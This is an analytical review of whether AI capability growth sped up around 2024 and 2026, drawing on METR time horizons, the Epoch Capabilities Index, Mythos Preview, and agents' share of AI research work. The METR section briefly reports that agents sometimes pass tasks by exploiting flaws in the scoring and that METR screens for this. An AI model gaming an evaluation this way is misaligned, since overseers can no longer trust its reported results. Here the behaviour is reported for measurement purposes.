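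Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first to become well known. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by o1 and GPT-4 Turbo. They found that repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of GPT-4 Turbo's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32, a change that would lengthen horizons.

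The size of the change is much less certain than its direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. Kwa and colleagues found a much shorter doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models. Estimates from a single year rest on a handful of models, so one unusually good or bad release can move them by weeks.

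The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite cut the doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. It lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even the 109 days from the old suite is far below 207, so the choice of tasks can explain some of the steepness but not most of it.

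### Equal multiples may not be equal steps

A constant doubling time is a natural measure of progress only if each doubling of task length takes about the same amount of additional skill. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average. Their curves were better than METR's straight line at predicting results that had been left out of the fit.

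The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is therefore not much harder for an AI than a 3-minute task. An AI has to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

This weakens the case for a sharp bend. The best models had horizons of a few minutes at the start of 2024 and crossed the flat stretch during the following year, so part of the rapid growth came from tasks that were easy to add. But growth after that stretch was also fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are both above it, with horizons of 60 and 320 minutes. Anthropic released them nine months apart, and the horizon doubled 2.4 times in that period, or about once every 113 days. An estimate from two models is crude, but the flat stretch does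 not affect it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

### Too few long tasks, and too few timed people

In its February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. With so few longer tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is imprecise, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The central value of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but as Lee points out, nobody can tell whether that apparent speed-up was real or due to chance.

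Lee's doubt applies to early 2026 and does little to weaken the evidence for the earlier change of slope. METR calculated the 89-day figure in January, before it had measured Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and no model in that fit had a horizon above five and a half hours. Kwa and colleagues also trust the slope more than any single value. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, so the growth rate hardly changes.

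METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack a usable measured time and have an expert's estimate instead. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human testers were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

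ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that treated the human times as estimates with errors and recalculated the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

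If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its true length, but the time between doublings would be the same. An error distorts the growth rate only if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster than METR estimated.

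METR also has to decide what counts as success. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and change the scores where necessary. The horizon of a model that often exploits such flaws depends on how strict those reviewers are.

### Success four times out of five

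The 80% horizon is closer to what a user can rely on than the 50% horizon, at which an agent fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for such gaps, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so an agent fails some short tasks every time and passes some long ones.

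The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, but the two grew at nearly the same rate in the original study, doubling every 204 and 207 days respectively. A stricter standard therefore delays the date at which an agent reaches a given task length, but the trend remains. METR cannot yet check very high standards, such as 99%, because it would need many more short tasks and very accurate measurements of how long they take humans.

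### Clean tasks and real work

The most serious problem is that METR's tasks differ from most work. They come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, involve no other people and have results that software can check. Witkin adds that few of them penalise mistakes or require an agent to use a limited resource sparingly. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so horizons may have grown faster on these tasks than on others. Epoch AI gives the same caveat about its own finding of an acceleration.

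Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that, among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, though even the messiest tasks were less messy than typical office work.

METR also tested agents on a few real code changes that its own programmers had needed. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon of ten hours therefore resembles ten hours of work by a capable newcomer, which an experienced colleague might finish in one or two.

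In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates from the companies' own records that agents doing everyday work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score computed from many benchmarks, gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

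Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview. The difference between contractors and maintainers could account for nearly all of that fifteenfold gap, since OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well. The two task lengths are therefore easier to reconcile than Naam suggests, but this doesn't address his point about growth.

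OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. Applying METR's formula to those four rates, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives a 50% horizon that grew from a little under an hour to well over two hours, doubling about every five months. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only slightly, to somewhere near Naam's 16 minutes, so the agents remained unreliable on short tasks.

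A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, especially when extrapolated far beyond them, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and METR can both be right. Horizons on real research seem to be growing nearly as fast as on METR's tasks at 50% reliability, but they may hardly be growing at the reliability that would let a researcher stop checking the work.

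METR's November tests included more tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Neither result can be expressed as a time horizon, because the difficulty of these tasks has little to do with how long they take. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

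### A change of slope, without a jump

The evidence favours a trend break around 2024 on software tasks with checkable results, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to between three and four and a half. Nothing yet indicates that it has kept shrinking. The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR found in January, though the tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, in which doubling times keep getting shorter, to the models released up to March 2025, and it fitted much worse than a steady exponential.

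AI Impacts counted only single advances worth at least ten years of earlier progress as jumps, and a jump of that size is harder to find here. Task length grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week in about three and a half years. That is about 9.4 doublings, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate of one every 207 days. All the extra growth since early 2023 therefore amounts to less than two years of earlier progress, spread across many models. By August 2025, as ryan_greenblatt observed, developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and no very large jump had followed.

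Agents also probably didn't cause the change in 2024, because the best models at the start of that year could complete tasks of only a few minutes and so could have done very little AI research. Reasoning models and more reinforcement learning are a better explanation. Agents may have helped keep up the pace since then, but time horizons don't measure their contribution separately from that of people, money and computing power.

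Amodei's claim concerns a later period, the summer of 2026, and the time horizons offer little evidence about it. METR added no models to its public chart between 8 May and the start of September, and its November results come from a different set of tasks. Suppose the doubling time had halved at the beginning of July, from 110 days to 55. By early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the longest horizon would have been about one and a half times as long as at the old rate. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, so even a doubling of the pace that summer could have gone unnoticed.

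## Whether general capability scores show a break in the trend

Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks, so a change in their slope could reflect progress in programming alone. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The best models usually approach the maximum score on a single benchmark within one to three years, but the combined index can track progress for longer.

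### How many tests become one scale

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Suppose an older model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a newer model on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the two models are in capability. The newer model's score on the hard benchmark then shows how hard that benchmark is, even though the older model was never tested on it. Epoch makes all these comparisons at once, across well over a hundred models.

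The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses σ, the S-shaped curve behind METR's time horizon:

expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates every *C*, *D* and *α* together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so a bend in the index over time can't come from an assumption about how fast AI improves.

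The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. What a point is worth on a given test depends on *α*. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (*α* = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (*α* = 0.21) |
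|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling about every 130 days, which fits METR's estimates.

### What a single score leaves out

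An average score hides uneven performance across fields. A model that improves greatly in mathematics and not at all elsewhere gets a moderately higher score, and a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field. Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only if the S-shaped curve is the right one. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish their best results or train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting, but it acknowledges that training for benchmarks can inflate scores.

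Past scores also change, because each new result alters the whole fit. In November 2026, Epoch replaced its statistical method with a Bayesian one, which gives each score a range of plausible values. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, said the change made the uncertainty estimates better justified and allowed direct comparisons between models. The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on this choice. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI alone implies a model 11 points more capable than a score of 99% does, although results on other benchmarks will bring the estimate back down.

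### The frontier since GPT-4

The scores below come from Epoch AI's series as it stood before the November change. Each model set a record among either reasoning or non-reasoning models when it came out. The two models used to set the scale have no interval.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
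| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
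| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch estimates that scores rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The first reasoning models also started higher. In December 2024, o1 scored 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That gap equals about 15 months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

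By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data, lists a top score of 174. But it lists GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in the table, so its scores probably come from a later fit. The 174 therefore does not belong at the end of this series.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The other two were indices that Epoch built in a similar way to the ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score and *t* the time in years:

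| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break chosen from the data | A constant pace or a trend break |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A pace that rises by the same amount every year |
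| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* > 1 | A pace that keeps rising |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | A pace that multiplies by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite capability at a fixed date |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, as the hyperbola of ship sizes did before it failed. Epoch therefore judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main test was each curve's average error on models released in the six months after each cut-off.

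Epoch ran the test on four versions of the data: only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily series. In one daily series, Epoch drew straight lines between records so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress. It also removed single models or blocks of days to see whether that changed which curve fit best.

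Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the conclusion held in all four versions of the data. Across those three measures, the reasoning split, which combined a one-off jump with a slope two to three times as steep, predicted best. Several curves with a continually rising pace also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The test is good evidence against a single steady trend since 2023, but it does not establish whether the pace changed once or is still rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect an acceleration caused by automated AI research. In its summary of the paper, Epoch cautions that the detection test assumes a single break, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

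Two of the three measures also share some of their evidence. Epoch's mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath, which is a collection of very hard problems, and a mock version of an American school competition.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have done little recent training for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break. Still, the missing acceleration is notable because the benchmark is about building machine-learning systems.

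### GPT-4's early lead

The frontier series probably exaggerates the size of the break because it begins with GPT-4, an unusually strong model. Starting that high makes the early trend look flat and later gains look steep by comparison. No rival's model came within five points of GPT-4 during 2023, and the record score barely rose for almost a year.

The other leading companies' models show a smaller change. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic's models gained about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then about 16.5 a year up to Fable 5. Google's gained about 12.5 points in the year from PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, then about 15.5 a year up to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Anthropic's yearly gain therefore rose by about half and Google's by about a quarter, while the frontier's more than doubled.

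These rates are rough because the early scores are imprecise (the interval for PaLM 2 runs from 106 to 127). Epoch also found an acceleration in its test on the main releases of all three companies and in its test on time horizons. The break looks real, but progress in general capability may have sped up by well under a factor of two.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Much of the argument over whether the pace rose again in 2026 concerns one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and did not release it to the public. Epoch had not scored it when the argument began, so people relied on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks.

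Anthropic fitted a trend with a bend at Opus 4.6 and found that the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. At that rate, two months bring as much progress as eight and a half months did before. When Anthropic put the bend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the factor was only 1.9. The estimate is this sensitive to the placement of the bend because it rests on very little data, nearly all of it from Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, read the same chart as showing about six months of progress in two months.

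Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which he considered on trend. Todd notes that 161 is probably a little high, because Anthropic assigned 130 to a later and better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line from GPT-5 rising 14 points a year reaches 159.3 by the date of the announcement, so a score of 161 would be about six weeks ahead of that line.

A reader commenting on Todd's review pointed out that both interpretations use the same measurements. They differ mainly in what they compare Mythos Preview with. Epoch scored Opus 4.6 at 155.0, so Mythos Preview was a gain of about six points for Anthropic, or five months of progress at the usual rate. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 sixteen days after Mythos Preview. The new model was therefore a modest step for the industry as a whole. Todd thinks Anthropic,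 which had been behind, may simply have caught up.

A larger training run could explain the jump in Mythos Preview's score. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times the size. He suspects that Anthropic increased its training compute by more than it could repeat, which would bring future gains forward and produce a jump rather than a break in the trend. ryan_greenblatt guessed that the run used about 10²⁷ operations, which is close to the industry's long-run trend, so its size may have been unusual only for Anthropic. The larger run is also supported as an explanation by Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, which came from a smaller and cheaper line and scored in line with the old trend. It was released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced.

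Todd considered two explanations that would imply a lasting acceleration. The first was that agents might be learning general skills of planning and error correction that carry over to tasks of any length. One reader objected that a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks is not therefore good at leading a project for years. The second was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. Todd doubted this because he thought their actual productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify to human research, but conceded that it could not support this publicly without revealing the research.

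Todd may be right that the two indices weight skills differently. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic work, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. He proposed watching the 80% time horizon, and expected about six hours for Mythos Preview if its gain on agentic tasks was real. METR later measured about four hours, which is below his figure but still two doublings above the one hour he gives for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may well, therefore, have been further ahead on agentic work than on general capability.

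### After Mythos Preview

Todd's other test was whether the next big releases would also be above trend. If the slope of 67 points a year had continued from 161 in April, the frontier would have been near 173 by 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Even a doubled slope of 28 points a year would have given about 166, at the top of Fable 5's interval. No model beat Fable 5's score in June or July.

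Fable 5's score may be slightly too low. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that the model's safeguards blocked some prompts, which evaluators could either count as failures or pass to the weaker Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its own index. Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly, had no independent scores.

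The only figure for the autumn, Globaia's 174, can at least be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, because their scores stay the same in every fit. The frontier took 13½ months to gain the 20 points between them, a rate of about 18 points a year. If the 174 dates from November 2026, the next 24 points took about 15 months, or about 19 points a year. The earlier period includes the jump to reasoning models, however, so the underlying rate may have risen modestly since. The 174 is second-hand and its date is uncertain, so it cannot settle Amodei's claim about the summer, but it gives no sign of a drastic change.

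### Revenue and the price of computing power

Todd also looked for an acceleration outside benchmarks, using revenue because it is hard to game. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and 8 times at an annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, and combining two steady growth rates produces a rising one. For example, if one company starts with 90 units of revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third without either company accelerating.

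Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its old rate in the first quarter of 2026, at an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd doubted this could last because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers. Revenue also depends on price, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt a tool, so it can surge some time after the tool becomes capable enough to be useful.

The price of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in the four months before Todd's review. Todd argued that companies might pay something like $50 an hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip, if AI could fully replace office staff. The chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run around ten GPT-5-level workers. A rising price could therefore be an early sign of systems valuable enough to speed up research. It could equally come from the popularity of programming agents, which could do an hour-long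 task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell.

### What could have caused the break in 2024

The index has been at a higher level since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and this timing fits well with reasoning models having caused the rise. The best comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base as V3, an ordinary model it had released 25 days earlier. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, and their intervals do not overlap. But the "Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about a point higher than the ordinary version, so the size of the effect varied.

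Reasoning models cannot explain all of the gains, because the frontier rose by 3.5 points between February and June 2024, before any of them came out. Non-reasoning models also gained about 11 points in the year to February 2025, after gaining almost nothing the year before. Some of that speedup comes from GPT-4's early lead, and some may come from better training unrelated to reasoning.

Reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, and Epoch AI does not try to separate their effects. Reasoning at length also takes more computation per answer. Comparisons within one generation give some idea of what extra inference compute adds. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each question, scored 0.3 points above the standard version for GPT-5 and 3 points above it for GPT-5.5. The standard versions gained about 12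 points a year between those two releases, so greater computation per answer accounts for part of the frontier's recent slope. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents also grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6 times.

The start of training aimed at benchmarks is harder to date. Developers had reasons to chase high scores long before 2024, but reinforcement learning gave them a much more effective way to do it on checkable tasks. The results fit this explanation, since the measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, while WeirdML did not speed up. A model trained to solve checkable problems may really be better at them, but the gains may carry over poorly to other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none of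 them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result cannot show the rate of improvement without the same test on older models.

Agents' help with research is the least plausible explanation for the 2024 break, because agents could do so little at that time. The timing fits 2026 much better. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated by November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Yet from GPT-5 to Fable 5 the frontier gained about 15 points a year, close to the rate since the first reasoning models. If agents were already contributing substantially by June, their help may have offset growing difficulty elsewhere, keeping progress steady instead of accelerating it.

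## What agents do in AI research, and where they fail

The most direct evidence of what agents contribute is in the daily work of the laboratories, but outsiders see little of it. They depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Benchmarks are public, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that high scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

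### The stages of AI research

Suppose a team suspects that changing the order of the training data would make a model better at mathematics. It has to decide whether the question is worth its time, design an experiment, and write the code. It then runs the experiment on a small model, fixes whatever breaks, and judges whether any improvement is real. Finally, someone decides whether to use the change in the next large model.

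OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a similar scheme from Epoch AI. In November 2026, it published estimates of how often agents complete various kinds of task without help. The rates below come from OpenAI and two news reports, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

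| Stage | What agents do in late 2026 | OpenAI's estimated success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Very little; people set priorities | – |
| Designing the experiment | Suggest hypotheses and changes; people supply most of the main ideas | – |
| Writing code | Write most of it | Research infrastructure 43%; training and test environments 29%; systems for running finished models 25% |
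| Running and debugging | Launch and watch training runs, trace crashes, answer technical questions | Monitoring runs 79%; technical questions 72%; launching runs 35% |
| Judging results | Analyse data and draft reports, which people check | Analysis 58%; communication 69% |
| Deciding what to scale up | Very little; people decide | – |

Agents have taken over coding more completely than any other stage of AI research, yet their success rates on it are low. An agent that writes every line of a program but needs a person to correct it three times would get credit for all of the code, though not for completing the task alone.

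### Writing the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of their share of research. A thousand lines of routine conversion count for more than a one-line change to the training method that took someone a month to find. The share also rises when agents take on work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost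 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Many Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

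The company also uses a Claude model to judge whether agents succeed in real programming sessions. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. For the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The gap between this rate and OpenAI's 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work is weak evidence of a difference between their models, because the companies used different tasks and judges.

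In Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two or three days. The engineer did not know the cause in advance, but it was easy to check whether a fix worked, because the crashes would stop.

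### Running and speeding up experiments

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which resembles a small research project. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

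The gain is large, but how large it looks depends on how it is measured. A threefold speed-up cuts running time by 67%, and a 52-fold speed-up cuts it by 98%. The human figure is the time people need to reach a modest target, so it does not show how far they would get in a month. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains a company's main models, which probably leaves much less waste for an agent to find.

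Agents have also taken over some of the routine work of fixing broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with this, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people.

In an experiment reported by the Russian business magazine Инк in November, GPT-6 Astra repaired another model by editing its parameters directly, without further training. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is small, tended to get stuck in loops, and hit its length limit in 93% of answers. After about 20 hours, Astra had found a change to 0.016% of the parameters that cut unfinished answers by two thirds. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the gain came from letting the model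 finish its answers, not from new mathematical knowledge. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model, had no notable effect.

### Choosing a direction and judging results

Planning is still mostly human work. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, though this measure understates planning because a decision that settles a month of work may take one sentence. Interviews with the researchers are more informative. Those working on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every main idea they named, and the models helped carry them out, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

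Pre-training researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages of training) and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. These recollections are imprecise, since people may forget where an idea came from or prefer to think it was theirs, but they suggest that agents have begun to contribute to the design stage in at least one area.

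Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It went through programming sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

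This is some evidence of improvement, but the test included only cases where the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could do better in more than half of them and still have worse judgement than the researchers overall. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. A model that can suggest a good next step may also be unable to produce hundreds of them in sequence.

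### How much of the work agents lead

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index intended to measure how much responsibility Claude has, as well as how much code it writes. The headline figure is the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude is in charge of a piece of work and a person supervises (level AL4). That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

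The index addresses the question more directly than a count of lines of code, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic's models made the ratings, and a model may rate a similar model's work too generously. The total also depends on how the company divides its research into pieces and weights them. If many pieces were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to AL4. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore does not mean that Claude became 26 times as good at research, or that research became 26% faster.

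OpenAI's milestone is different: an automated "research intern", which it announced on 6 September that it had achieved. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A system that needs that much help would still fit the definition, because people choose and specify its tasks.

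By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that nobody has shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Each OpenAI researcher was also running more experiments than ever before, but the company's computing power had grown considerably, so the increase cannot be credited to agents alone.

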